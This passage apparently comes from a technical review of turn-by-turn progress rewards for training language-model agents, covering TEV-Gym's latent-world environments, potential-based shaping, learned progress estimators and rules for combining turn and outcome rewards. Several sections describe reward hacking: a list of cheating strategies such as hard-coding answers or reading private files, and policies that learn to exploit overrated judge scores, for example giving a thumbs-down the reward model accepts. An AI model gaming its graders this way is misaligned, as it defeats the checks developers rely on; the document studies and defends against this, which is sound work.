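Hu and colleagues built their training environments, TEV-Gym, for this kind of inspection. A generator program first creates a complete, correct version of the data behind a task, called the latent world. For the data-warehouse task, it contains a retailer's customers, products and sales. The program writes this data to ordinary files, confirms that it can recover the latent world exactly from them, and then damages the files according to a plan, for example by duplicating some records and deleting others. The agent receives the damaged files and instructions to build a clean database.

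The program knows the correct contents of every table because it made the data before damaging them. In one accounting example, the environment is hard for the agent but still has an exact answer. A company's annual filing lists its cash as $239 million, an amended filing lists $243 million, and a structured data feed lists $246 million. The agent also has a policy document that ranks these sources, and under its rules the answer is $246 million.

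Like Rana and Ivanov's specifications, the latent world is a single source for the instructions, the input files and the checks. Coding agents wrote the generators, and Hu's team reviewed the specifications. After that, producing another environment takes a median of 30 seconds of processor time and requires no language model. The collection has 1,170 environments in seven areas of computing and mathematics, with a median of six stages and twelve input files. Gemini 3.6 Flash needed a median of 12.4 minutes per attempt, compared with at most 2 minutes on the earlier synthetic collections that Hu and colleagues could time.

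### Scoring a graph of stages

The generator also produces a graph of the stages, which records which ones depend on which. In the warehouse, the links between tables depend on the tables of customers and products and on the table of sales. From this graph, Hu and colleagues derive a list of checkable conditions on the agent's output, each with a weight $w_v$, and the weights add up to 1. A scorer compares the output with the latent world and gives condition v a score $c_v(s)$ between 0 and 1. The potential is

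$$\Phi(s)=\sum_v w_v\,\tilde c_v(s)$$

where $\tilde c_v(s)$ is the lowest score among condition v and everything it depends on, directly or indirectly. A stage therefore can't earn more than its weakest prerequisite.

To see the effect, apply the rule to the sales workbook, with equal weights and a table of monthly totals that depends on the dates, the duplicates and the euro amounts. Suppose the agent has converted half of the amounts and built a table that looks mostly right:

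| Step | Own score | Credit after the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Real dates | 1 | 1 |
| No duplicates | 1 | 1 |
| Amounts in euros | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Category formula | 0 | 0 |
| Monthly totals | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| File name | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0.72 | 0.67 |

Improving the table to a perfect 1 earns no reward, because the unconverted amounts cap its credit at 0.5. Converting the remaining amounts raises the credit for two steps and increases the potential from 0.67 to 0.80. The cap therefore rewards finishing the work that later stages need.

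The potential depends only on the current files, so it falls when the agent overwrites a correct table with a bad one. Two agents that reach the same files by different methods get the same reward, so the reward doesn't favor one reference route. For the same reason, the potential couldn't enforce the printer rule unless the files recorded when things happened. An agent that ordered first and got approval later would leave the same list of completed stages as one that asked first. Tev's graph describes which results depend on which, whereas a reward machine tracks the order of the agent's actions.

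### What keeping the final potential changes

At each turn the agent receives a quarter of the change in potential, and the last turn also receives 1 if the agent submits its work and a strict checker accepts it. Since the potential starts at 0, the changes add up to its final value, and the whole rollout earns

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{passes}] + 0.25\,\Phi(s_T)$$

where $s_T$ is the state of the files at the end. Hu and colleagues deliberately keep the final potential, and so change the objective, because a group of failures would otherwise give no signal.

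According to their appendix, every passing rollout still outscores every failed one after the change, so no single rollout can gain by giving up completion for partial progress. A deterministic policy that is best under one reward is also best under the other.

The ranking of policies by average reward doesn't survive. Let one policy pass with probability p₁ and a more successful one with probability p₂. The less successful policy can still earn more if

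$$p_2-p_1 < \frac{0.25\,(1-p_1)}{1.25} = 0.2\,(1-p_1)$$

In the worst case, the less successful policy almost completes the task when it fails, while the more successful one makes almost no progress when it fails. The bold policy, which succeeds 60% of the time, is far enough ahead of the cautious one to be safe, but it would lose to the cautious one if it succeeded less than 12.5% of the time. The untrained 27-billion-parameter model solved about 3% of the environments, and at that level most differences between policies are smaller than 0.2.

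A smaller weight on progress would shrink this range. With 0.05 instead of 0.25, a gap of about 5 percentage points would always be enough for the more successful policy to earn the higher average reward. But the bound applies only to average rewards, and in a group where every rollout fails, progress has its full effect however small the weight is. Hu and colleagues used 0.25 throughout and didn't tune it. They argue that any distortion would show up in their pass rates, because those depend only on the strict checker.

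In the 24 warehouse groups where every rollout failed, the final potentials clustered at a few levels. They were 0.05 when the agent had produced a readable file with part of the right structure, 0.26 when every table was partly loaded, and 0.69 when the structure and the sales table were complete. The higher clusters were at 0.78, 0.90 and 1. In the group where one agent finished the warehouse but did not submit it, two others submitted incomplete warehouses and five ran out of text budget.

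The probe shows that the potential can rank failed attempts at this task. It gives no evidence that training on that ranking leads to success on the task, because the trained model also failed every time.

### Tests for exploits

Before accepting an environment, Hu and colleagues run 14 cheating strategies on it, such as leaving the output empty, copying the inputs, producing a correctly formatted file with no real content, hard-coding the answer for one seed, and trying to read private files. Each must score exactly 0 under both the strict checker and the progress scorer.

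CUA-Gym tested only the untouched files and the finished work. Other tests cover the states in between. The potential must lie between 0 and 1 on partly correct outputs, rise to 1 along the reference solution, and fall when a test damages completed work. Each part of the reward must drop when a test breaks what that part is supposed to measure. The grade must stay the same when a correct output is rewritten without changing its meaning, which guards against checks like the one that rejected the REPT formula in CUA-Gym's padding task.

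Two solvers must also produce identical outputs for every seed. The solvers, the strict checker and the progress scorer share no code, so an error in one doesn't automatically carry over to another. The same error could still appear in several programs if the coding agents that helped write them each misread the same requirement.

These tests are the most thorough described so far, but they cover only the 14 strategies that Hu and colleagues thought of in advance. An agent can discover others during training, so passing the tests makes an exploit less likely but doesn't rule it out.

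### Results

Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B on all 1,170 environments. They tested it on 18 tasks from the computing and mathematics part of a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam, and on tasks from several versions of Terminal-Bench, which measures command-line work. The columns give the share of single attempts that fully solved a task:

| Test | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam, 18 tasks | 12% | 16% |
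| Terminal-Bench 3.0, 22 selected tasks | 9% | 14% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, 18 selected tasks | 4% | 10% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, 89 tasks | 76.4% | 79.4% |

After training, the model solved 28% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam at least once in five attempts, up from 17%. Hu and colleagues note in their abstract that this matches GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, but those models also solve 28% in a single attempt, while the trained model solves 16%. The whole gain in solved tasks came from the eight mathematics and science tasks. The model solved none of the five machine-learning tasks before or after training, and one in five coding and systems tasks both times.

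Hu and colleagues also applied the recipe to a larger model, GLM-5.3-Flash. Its single-attempt rate rose from 20% to 27% on the Terminal-Bench 3.0 tasks and from 29% to 37% on the 4.0 tasks. Its five-attempt rate rose by five points on the first set and didn't change on the second. They conclude that training mainly made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve, rather than enabling it to solve new ones. The reward was designed to help with tasks that no attempt solves, so this result is weaker than one might hope.

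These results compare trained models with untrained ones, so they mix the effect of the progress reward with the effect of the environments. To separate the two, Hu and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 264 of the easier environments with different rewards, and tested it on the same 18 tasks from Agents' Last Exam. The mean score in the table includes the benchmark's own partial credit:

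| Training reward | Mean score | Mean of best of five | Solved within five attempts | GPU-hours per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.25 | 0.33 | 6% | n/a |
| Final result only | 0.25 | 0.32 | 6% | 16.7 |
| Changes in potential plus final result | 0.29 | 0.40 | 11% | 9.0 |
| Same, with all turns pooled | 0.28 | 0.35 | 6% | 10.9 |
| Potential itself at every turn, plus final result | 0.29 | 0.35 | 6% | 9.7 |

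Training on the final result alone did not improve the model, while every reward that used the potential raised the mean score by 0.03 or 0.04. Each training step also took nearly twice as much computing time with the final result alone, probably because the system discards groups in which every rollout has the same reward and samples new ones.

The gain in complete solutions is much less certain. Single-attempt success was 7% with the full method and 6% with every other reward, and the difference between 11% and 6% within five attempts is one task out of 18. All the runs used the same random seed, so the table doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. Hu and colleagues say the advantage over rewarding only the final result is larger for the 27-billion-parameter model, but they give comparison scores only for the 9-billion-parameter model.

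The version in the last row of the table adds the potential directly to the reward at every turn and credits each turn only with its own reward. An agent that has reached a potential of 0.9 therefore receives about the same reward for checking a table it has already built for the tenth time as it did for building it, as long as it damages nothing. This gives it little reason to submit before its text budget runs out. Hu and colleagues report, without giving figures, that this version produced longer rollouts and that more of them ran out of budget before submission. Its mean score equalled the full method's, and it scored lower only on the best of five attempts. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for rewarding progress on these tasks than for any particular way of spreading that reward over the turns.

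All of this depends on having the correct answer before the task is created. When choosing tasks to imitate, Hu and colleagues left out tasks that need live services and open-ended tasks that ask the agent only to improve something. To give partial credit for such work, a developer needs another way to estimate the agent's progress, because there is no hidden world to compare the agent's files with.

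## Can a trained model judge how far an agent has got?

When an agent operates a phone app or a robot arm, a scoring program often has no data for measuring progress before the last turn. The developer may have no access to the app's data, and no file records that a gripper has come close to the right handle. A progress estimator can instead predict how much of the task is complete, usually as a number between 0 and 1. These predictions contain errors, and training pushes the policy towards any situation the estimator overrates.

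### Learning progress from successful rollouts

*PROGRM* (2025), from a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, trains a progress estimator for agents that operate the phone app of WikiHow, a site of how-to articles. The estimator needs many partly finished rollouts to learn from, with the correct progress labeled at each turn, and nobody had written such labels. Labeling progress by time, so that turn 5 of a ten-turn success counts as 50%, would credit an agent for waiting or scrolling. It would also give no sensible label to a rollout that completed most of the task and then failed.

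The team instead derives the labels from the actions that successful rollouts have in common:

1. Group the successful rollouts for a task by similarity, and extract a recipe from each group. The recipe is the longest sequence of actions that the rollouts share in the same order, though other actions may come in between. Two rollouts count as similar if their shared sequence covers more than 60% of the shorter one.
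2. Compare each rollout, successful or failed, with the recipes and pick the one of which it completes the largest share.
3. Label each matching action by its position in the recipe, so that the third of five actions gets 3/5. An action that matches nothing keeps the label of the last one that did.

Suppose the task is to find an article about cleaning keyboards and bookmark it. One successful rollout scrolls before opening the article, and another opens it, goes back and opens it again. They share a recipe of five actions: tap the search box, type a query, submit it, open the article, bookmark it. A third rollout rates the article instead of bookmarking it, and fails:

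| Action | Progress label | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Taps the search box | 0.2 | +0.2 |
| Types a query | 0.4 | +0.2 |
| Waits | 0.4 | 0 |
| Submits the search | 0.6 | +0.2 |
| Opens the article | 0.8 | +0.2 |
| Scrolls down | 0.8 | 0 |
| Rates the article | 0.8 | 0 |

Two agents rarely type the same query word for word, so typed text counts as a partial match if its meaning is similar. Most other actions must match exactly.

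The labelling rule has some gaps. If an agent opens and bookmarks the wrong article, it misses the fourth position but matches the fifth, so its last action gets a label of 1.0 even though the task failed. Picking the recipe by the share completed also favours short recipes, which are easier to complete. Because the matched positions only go up, the labels within a rollout never fall, even if the agent undoes earlier steps.

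The team collected 7,725 rollouts from two models, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o-mini, as training data and expanded them to 10,438. It made extra failed rollouts by pairing one task's instruction with another task's actions or by letting an agent act at random, and extra successful ones by adding or removing pointless actions, such as scrolling down and up again. Where no rollout had solved a task, the team wrote a solution by hand.

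The estimator is Qwen2.5-7B with a small network on top that outputs a number between 0 and 1. It receives the task, the list of all actions so far and the current screen. It doesn't receive earlier screens, because they would make the input too long. For a label $p^*$ and a prediction $\hat p$, the loss is

$$L = -p^*\log \hat p - (1-p^*)\log(1-\hat p)$$

which is smallest when the two are equal. If the label is 0.8, predicting 0.8 costs 0.50 and predicting 0.4 costs 0.84. When the same situation occurs in the data with different labels, the best prediction is their average.

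The reward for each turn is the change in predicted progress since the previous turn, and these rewards replace the outcome reward. Rewarding the change over the last three turns instead lowered the trained policy's success rate from 62% to 54%, presumably because actions that did nothing shared the credit for a recent gain.

This reward doesn't meet the conditions for leaving the best policy unchanged. The final prediction isn't reset to zero, so a policy earns more for ending in situations the estimator rates highly, whether or not it succeeded. The training also discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.9 per turn but leaves the potential undiscounted, so an agent that gains 0.2 and loses it on the next turn has a net gain of 0.02.

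### How much did the estimator help?

The policy was also a Qwen2.5-7B model. It solved 31.3% of the 150 test tasks before training and 56.0% after imitating successful rollouts. The team then trained it further with different rewards. One baseline used an outcome model, trained on the same rollouts to judge only whether the whole task succeeded.

| Reward in the final stage | Test tasks solved | Share of failed rollouts that the reward model accepted |
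|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 84 of 150 (56.0%) | n/a |
| Outcome model | 88 of 150 (58.7%) | 53% |
| Estimator, labels from recipes | 89 of 150 (59.3%) | 18% |
| Estimator, labels from the app's own milestones | 93 of 150 (62.0%) | 4% |

The estimator with recipe labels beat the outcome model by one task. Labels based on milestones gave a larger gain, but they relied on a test version of the WikiHow app that reports milestones, which most apps don't. Longer training raised the milestone version to 67.3%, but the paper doesn't report an equally long run for the outcome model. It also doesn't include a policy trained on the environment's success check. That would have been a stronger baseline than the outcome model, which accepted more than half of the failures as successes.

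The recipe estimator was far better than the outcome model at recognising failures, yet the policies trained on them ended up almost equally good. Part of the difference in accuracy may come from training. The team seems to have tested each reward model on rollouts from the policy trained on it, since the share of real successes in each test equals that policy's success rate. By then each policy had had time to learn what its reward model would score highly. For example, when the task was to give an article a thumbs-up, some policies trained on the outcome model or the recipe estimator gave it a thumbs-down, and the reward models sometimes scored this highly. On tasks of this kind, which require an operation within an article, both policies did worse than the policy trained only by imitation (78.4% and 82.4% against 84.3%).

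### Judging single actions

Some reward models judge whether each action was good, without estimating how much of the task is complete. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes several. GUI-Shepherd learns from human annotations to score each action and give a reason. GUI-PRA selects the relevant parts of the history and examines how the screen has changed before it scores an action.

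In *ClawGUI*, Tang, Lu and colleagues (2026) use a general model, Qwen3.5-72B, to judge whether each action contributed to the task. The model receives the screenshots before and after the action and the list of earlier actions, and its score is added to the outcome reward. The phone agent they trained, which has 2 billion parameters, initially solved 11.1% of the 117 screen-only tasks in the MobileWorld benchmark. Training with GRPO and the outcome reward raised this to 14.5%. The full method raised it to 17.1%, solving three more tasks than that.

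Tang and colleagues attribute the extra gain to dense rewards, but they also changed the training algorithm, so the experiment doesn't show what the judge contributed. The full method uses GiGPO, which also compares actions that different rollouts took in the same state, and this can improve credit assignment without a judge.

Adding up scores for single actions can also favour long routes. If every approved action gets the same score, an agent that needs eight sensible taps gets twice the total of one that needs four. Rewarding the change in progress at each turn largely avoids this, because the changes add up to at most 1 however many turns the agent takes.

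### Grouping actions into subgoals

The screens just before and after an action are often not enough to tell whether it was useful. Opening a settings menu may be the first step towards the goal or a detour, and only later turns show which. A model that sees only a few turns can miss this evidence, while a list of milestones written in advance may give no credit to an agent that takes a different valid route.

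One answer is to revise the milestones during training. Shang and colleagues (2026) describe Adaptive Milestone Reward (ADMIRE), which extracts checkable milestones from successful rollouts and assigns credit differently in successful and failed ones. Like MileGPO, ADMIRE cannot extract milestones for a task that no rollout solves.

Shang and colleagues wait until a rollout has finished and then divide it into the subgoals that the agent actually pursued. They use the same model, Qwen3.6-27B, for every stage:

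1. It reads the instruction and what the agent wrote at each turn, and splits the rollout into consecutive groups of turns, each with one subgoal.
2. For each group, it writes a reference consisting of the state the group should reach, the constraints to check and a sensible way to get there. An agent may take another route if the result satisfies the instruction.
3. It looks at the group's screenshots and gives each action two labels. One says whether the action was completed, and the other says whether it was a milestone, useful, exploratory, redundant or harmful. A fixed table turns the two labels into a score between 0 and 1.
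4. It scores each whole group with the same table, then reconsiders these scores after reading the conclusions for all groups.

The reward for an action is its own score multiplied by its group's score. Suppose an agent must order a printer and spends five turns searching the company's list of approved models, which form one group. If the group was only partly completed, it scores 0.4, so a completed milestone action, which scores 1.0, earns 0.4. A redundant click scores 0.2, so it earns 0.2 even if the group scores 1.0. If the model labels the group as failed, all five actions earn 0, including any that were right.

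The grouping made the judge more accurate. On CUARewardBench, a set of computer-use rollouts in which people marked important good and bad actions, the method agreed with the human labels 81.3% of the time. The same model reached 67.3% and 70.8% with two standard prompts. The method was less accurate when it treated the whole rollout as one group (75.7%), used fixed windows of five screenshots (73.7%), or added the action and group scores instead of multiplying them (76.9%).

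Ordinary actions are much harder to judge than important ones. On CUAStepBench, where people labelled every step, the method found 57.2% of the mistakes, but only 30.6% of the steps it flagged were actually mistakes. Training on these scores would discourage many acceptable actions.

The training results are positive but uncertain. Shang and colleagues trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a screen-operating agent, on OSWorld tasks in a browser, a spreadsheet program and a presentation program. Averaged over three runs, the untrained model solved 22.6% of tasks. Training with GRPO raised this to 30.4% with the outcome reward and 34.5% with the extra action scores. Using action scores from another model, SeekJudge, in the same way gave 31.4%. The untrained model's result is also a three-run average, so the runs are probably repeated tests of the same model, not repeated trainings.

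The difference matters because training adds more noise than testing. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) repeatedly trained a 35-billion-parameter computer-use agent to correct specific mistakes. The result hardly changed when they repeated the test, but it did when they repeated the training. On the hardest case, nearly half the variance came from which data the training used. They estimate that if other experiments were as variable as theirs, a single run would give the wrong direction for an improvement of the usual published size about a third of the time. It isn't clear that any of the three gains for screen-operating agents described here was measured over repeated training runs.

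### Potentials for robots from pairs of images

For robots, the most practical source of progress scores is a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input. Such models are poor at assigning exact percentages, so Müller and Kudenko instead give the model two camera images of the robot's workspace and a one-sentence goal, and ask which image is closer to the goal.

A small network then learns a score r for each image that reproduces the answers. It assumes that the probability of preferring image 1 to image 2 is

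$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}$$

The potential is this score, mapped into the range from 0 to 0.9 and set to 0 in terminal states. The robot's policy is a separate small network that takes the positions of the arm and the objects as input, but not the images.

This design meets the theorem's conditions more fully than any other in this section. The reward is the discounted change in a potential whose final value is zero. Because a network produces the potential, the same image always gets the same score between updates. The network changes as new answers arrive, so the system recalculates the rewards of all stored moves after each update. This ensures that both potentials in each reward come from the same version of the network.

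Müller and Kudenko compared their potential-based method with RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that adds the learned score directly to the reward. The two performed about equally well on two tasks. On three others, pressing a button, turning a stove knob and flipping a light switch, adding the score directly interfered with learning and could leave the robot with a worse policy. Averaged over five training runs, the robot learned faster with the potential-based method than with the outcome reward alone on all five tasks.

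It did so with unreliable labels. On 10,000 comparisons per task, the two small vision-language models matched the true ordering between 47.7% and 75.3% of the time. Always choosing the same side would have given 49.5%. One of the models preferred whichever image came second in 81% to 94% of cases. When a pair is shown in both orders, picking the second image each time gives contradictory answers that pull the two images' scores together, so the bias mostly weakens the potential rather than reversing it.

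Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with a program that gave correct answers at a chosen rate. Robots opening a door learned faster once about 60% of the answers were right. When every answer was wrong, they learned slowly at first but still learned to open the door, as the theory predicts. They ended up doing better than robots trained without shaping, perhaps because any extra reward made them explore more. Some of the benefit in the main experiments may therefore not come from recognising progress.

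These robots learn from single stored moves. When GRPO trains a language-model agent on whole rollouts, such a potential cancels out, so developers who want it to have an effect have to break one of the theorem's conditions.

### World Potential Model

In *World Potential Model*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) use a model to judge the progress of language-model agents in two text simulations, ALFWorld for household chores and ScienceWorld for school science experiments. For each task, a model reads the description and one successful expert rollout, then writes a list of milestones with a progress value for each. In their example, the agent has to find a cup (0.10), pick it up (0.25) and carry it to the sink (0.40), with further milestones up to 1. During training, another model, Qwen3-VL-32B, reads the agent's transcript and decides which milestone the agent has reached. This model isn't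 trained on the tasks and doesn't see the expert rollout.

In separate tests, seven general models picked the more advanced of two transcripts 92.5% of the time on average, and placed a transcript on the right rung 74.7% of the time. The model used in training found the right rung in 86.7% of ALFWorld cases and 70.0% of ScienceWorld cases. But Zhao and colleagues dropped pairs whose progress differed by 0.12 or less from the ALFWorld pairwise test. Training rewards the change in progress over a single turn, which is often that small.

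The reward for a turn is the outcome reward plus $0.99\,\Phi(x_{t+1}) - \Phi(x_t)$, where x is the transcript. Moving from finding the cup to holding it adds 0.99 × 0.25 − 0.10, or about 0.15. Holding the cup for another turn without progress subtracts 0.0025. If the returns also used a discount of 0.99, the potentials between the current turn and the end would cancel. Zhao and colleagues multiply the discount by a further 0.95, which leaves some of each later potential in the return, and they also keep the final potential. They state that this isn't the construction that preserves the best policy. It favors early progress. If two three-turn rollouts both end on the top rung, the one that got there on its first turn gets full credit from the potentials, and the one that got there on its last turn gets about 0.90 of that, ignoring the 0.99.

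The table shows success rates averaged over three training runs with different random seeds:

| Trained model | Benchmark | GRPO, outcome reward only | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | ALFWorld | 53.9% | 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ALFWorld | 68.7% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | ALFWorld | 48.4% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | ScienceWorld | 51.6% | 55.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ScienceWorld | 66.4% | 74.7% |
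| Qwen3-4B | ScienceWorld | 43.0% | 46.1% |

The new method beat the baseline in all six comparisons, by an average of 5.1 points, which is better evidence than any of the single comparisons for screen-operating agents. But besides adding the potential, the new method gives each turn of a rollout its own advantage, while the baseline gives every turn the same one. A run with separate returns for each turn but no potential would have shown how much of the gain comes from the judgements of progress. The potential also draws on one expert rollout per task, which the baseline doesn't use. The average gain was about the same in the two simulations even though the judge was much less accurate in ScienceWorld, so its accuracy doesn't seem to have limited the result.

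### What estimators get wrong

An estimator can learn to measure elapsed time instead of progress, because later turns are closer to the goal in most successful rollouts. The recipe labels in *PROGRM* counter this by staying level while the agent waits or scrolls, and *PROGRM* reports that policies trained on them got stuck in useless repetition less often. But the estimator still receives the complete list of past actions, and the length of that list shows how much time has passed. A direct test would add twenty pointless actions to the list, keep the screen unchanged and see whether the prediction rises. Zhao and colleagues compare transcripts from different rollouts, which makes position less useful as a clue, but the only baseline in their accuracy table is random guessing. Always choosing the longer transcript might also have scored well. Müller and Kudenko avoid the problem because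 their estimator sees a single image, which doesn't show how long the robot has been working.

A model that judges progress from images can miss information it needs. A fixed camera may not show whether the gripper is holding the handle, and Müller and Kudenko note that some pairs may be impossible to order from the images alone. A similar problem arises with screen-operating agents when they have changed something on an earlier screen. The list of actions shows that the agent tapped a switch, but not whether the switch was already on.

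The agent's own account isn't reliable evidence of progress. On one task, the agent that Sahu and Pandey studied clicked Send on an empty message because it believed it had already typed the text. On another, it never applied a search filter because it was sure the filter was on. On both tasks, an estimator that relies on the agent's written reasoning could credit it with progress it hadn't made. Shang and colleagues use that reasoning to divide the rollout into groups, then check each action against screenshots, and they tell the model in its prompt that the agent's text doesn't prove anything happened. They don't report how well this works on actions whose effects are invisible.

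Going back can be a mistake or the right thing to do. *PROGRM* gives an example in which an agent leaves the search results and then returns to them. The predicted progress falls and recovers, although the labels that trained the estimator never fall. With the training discount of 0.9, a drop of 0.2 that the agent recovers on the next turn reduces the discounted reward for the action that caused it by only 0.02, but a drop recovered five turns later reduces it by 0.08. These penalties are reasonable for an agent that hesitated. For an agent that has opened the wrong article, going back is the best action, and the reward will reflect this only if the estimator had already lowered its prediction when the wrong article appeared.

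Shang and colleagues handle this with a separate label for exploration. A completed exploratory action scores 0.4, which the group's score then reduces. Training compares each action's reward with the average over all actions in the eight rollouts, so it still discourages exploratory actions whose reward is below that average. When an agent loses progress but recovers it before the end, Zhao and colleagues' method penalizes the action that caused the loss by up to about 5% of the amount lost for each turn the loss lasts. The method doesn't distinguish necessary detours from mistakes.

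The estimator can also become less accurate as the policy changes. In *PROGRM*, the estimator learned mostly from rollouts by GPT-4o-mini and the original Qwen2.5-7B and then stayed fixed, while the policy could reach situations that never appeared in those rollouts. The thumbs-down errors are the kind of failure one would expect from this. Müller and Kudenko reduce the risk by repeatedly asking for new labels on images from the robot's recent attempts. But they measured accuracy on expert runs, which contain few of the odd positions that a learning robot gets into.

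Shang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues use a general model as the judge, so the judge isn't limited to a narrow training set that the policy could move beyond. The policy could still learn which screens or phrases the judge overrates. A developer could detect this by measuring the judge's accuracy on rollouts from both the start and the end of training. None of these experiments includes both measurements.

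## How are turn-by-turn rewards combined with the final result?

A progress estimator or a state check scores each turn, and the success check scores the whole rollout at the end. GRPO needs a single advantage for every action, so the developer has to combine the turn scores with the final score. The rule for combining them determines which turns of a failed rollout get credit, and whether a little progress can count for as much as success.

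### Five merging rules on one group

Return to the kitchen task, in which the agent must pick up an apple, open the fridge and put the apple inside. Each milestone earns 1/3 on the turn that reaches it, and success earns 1. Four rollouts of three turns each go as follows:

| Rollout | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Picks up the apple | Opens the fridge | Puts the apple inside | 1 |
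| B | Picks up the apple | Opens the fridge | Looks around | 0 |
| C | Picks up the apple | Looks around | Looks around | 0 |
| D | Looks around | Picks up the apple | Looks around | 0 |

The simplest rule adds a rollout's turn rewards to its outcome and compares the totals:

$$A_i = N\Big(o_i+\sum_k r_{i,k}\Big)$$

Here $o_i$ is the outcome of rollout i, $r_{i,k}$ is its reward at turn k, and N is GRPO's normalisation, which subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Every turn of the rollout receives the same $A_i$.

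Multi-turn GRPO normalises the signals separately. Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, give its formula as

$$A_{i,k} = N(o_i)+\sum_{l\ge k} N_l(r_{i,l})$$

where $N_l$ compares turn l only with turn l of the other rollouts. A turn therefore collects its own comparison, the comparisons of all later turns, and the comparison of outcomes.

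A third option puts the outcome into the last turn's reward and passes rewards back to earlier turns, shrinking them by a factor γ for each turn of distance. Ding, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization*, add up the discounted rewards and then normalise over all turns of all rollouts together. Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Induced Outcome Potential*, do the same two steps in the opposite order:

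$$A_{i,k}=N\Big(\sum_{l\ge k}\gamma^{\,l-k}r_{i,l}\Big)\qquad\text{or}\qquad A_{i,k}=\sum_{l\ge k}\gamma^{\,l-k}N(r_{i,l})$$

Finally, *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces BEACON, which compares a turn only with turns from rollouts that reached the same milestone.

The table shows the advantage each rule gives to turn 1, with γ = 0.9 for the discounted returns and, for BEACON, its own decay of 0.95 and a milestone reward of 1:

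| Rollout | Summed score | Multi-turn GRPO | Discount, then normalise | Normalise, then discount | BEACON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (apple) | +1.70 | +4.62 | +1.94 | +2.70 | +1.74 |
| B (apple) | −0.24 | 0 | +0.15 | −0.34 | −0.57 |
| C (apple) | −0.73 | −2.31 | −0.35 | −1.18 | −0.57 |
| D (looks around) | −0.73 | −2.31 | −0.40 | −1.27 | −0.62 |

Sizes in different columns aren't comparable, because a developer can rescale them with the learning rate. Within each column, C's useful first turn does at most slightly better than D's wasted one. This is because both rollouts ended with one milestone, and under all five rules, a turn's credit depends largely on what came after it. Picking up the apple still does better on average because A and B also did it, but an estimate from a single group is noisy.

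Swapping the order of discounting and normalising changes the sign of the advantage for B's first turn. If normalisation comes first, every turn without a reward is below average and gets −0.78 in this example. The first of twenty such turns in a row would have an advantage of about −6.9. This order therefore penalises each extra turn when the average reward is positive and favours extra turns when it is negative. This effect might partly explain why Hu, Dai and colleagues' agent settled on fewer searches and shorter responses than the two baselines trained without correct answers.

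### When a difference of 0.01 counts as much as success

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of a signal. If the developer normalises progress and outcome separately, the two come out equally large however small the differences in progress were. Suppose one rollout of four succeeds, and a different one is ahead on progress by 0.01:

| Rollout | Outcome | Progress | Normalised outcome | Normalised progress | Sum of the two | Normalised sum of raw scores |
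|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +1.15 | +1.73 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −1.15 | −0.59 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −1.15 | −0.59 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.51 | −0.58 | +1.73 | +1.15 | −0.56 |

With separate normalisation, the failed rollout 4 is reinforced exactly as strongly as the successful rollout 1. If the developer adds the raw scores before normalising, rollout 4 ends up only slightly ahead of the other failures. A progress estimator's predictions can easily vary by 0.01 from noise alone, so separate normalisation can reinforce that noise as strongly as success.

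Multi-turn GRPO repeats this at every turn. In a rollout of 40 turns, the first turn's advantage contains 40 normalised progress terms and one outcome term. If the progress terms were independent noise, their sum would typically be about √40 ≈ 6.3 times as large as the outcome term. Turns at which all rollouts earned the same reward contribute nothing, so the real ratio is usually lower.

A small weight on progress doesn't help if the developer applies it before normalising, because normalising divides it out. Tev's weight of 0.25 also cancels when every attempt in a group fails.

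A weight still has an effect if it is applied after each reward is normalised separately. With a weight of 0.1 on normalised progress, rollout 4 would get −0.40 and rollout 1 would get +1.67. In an all-failed group, the same 0.01 lead would get +0.17 instead of +1.73. The developer can therefore choose how strongly to train on all-failed groups, which isn't possible when the rewards are weighted and summed before normalisation. The disadvantage is that a large, real difference in progress counts no more than a difference of 0.01 would.

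BEACON avoids the problem in its milestone comparison by subtracting the average without dividing by the standard deviation, so a difference of 0.01 remains 0.01.

### Calibrating turn rewards for a customer-service agent

Modecrua and colleagues trained agents on the airline tasks of τ-bench, in which an agent looks up bookings, changes a database and talks to a simulated customer. Their first reward scheme compared each tool call with the task's reference solution. An exact match earned 1.0, a partial match 0.5 to 0.99, any lookup 0.3 and any other change to the database 0.1. The scheme subtracted 0.1 for an error and 0.2 for a duplicate call.

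Agents trained with multi-turn GRPO on these rewards got worse. The 30-billion-parameter model's success rate on test attempts fell from 58.0% to 54.0%, and a 4-billion-parameter model's fell from 63.8% to 57.3%. The researchers analysed 5,952 rollouts to find out why. Lookups were equally common in successful and failed rollouts (50.1% and 50.0%), so rewarding them gave the agent no information about success. In failed rollouts, a lookup received about +0.05 from its own comparison and about −0.87 from the outcome, so training discouraged it despite the reward. They call this advantage misalignment. It seems less serious than they suggest, because lookups in successful rollouts get a positive outcome term, and the two should roughly balance over many rollouts.

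Their remedy, iterative reward calibration, has three steps:

1. Collect rollouts and measure how strongly each type of tool call correlates with success.
2. Set each type's reward in proportion to that correlation, or to 0 if the correlation is negligible. Lookups went from 0.3 to 0, and database changes outside the reference solution from 0.1 to −0.1.
3. Compute the resulting advantages, check that each type gets the intended sign, and repeat if one doesn't.

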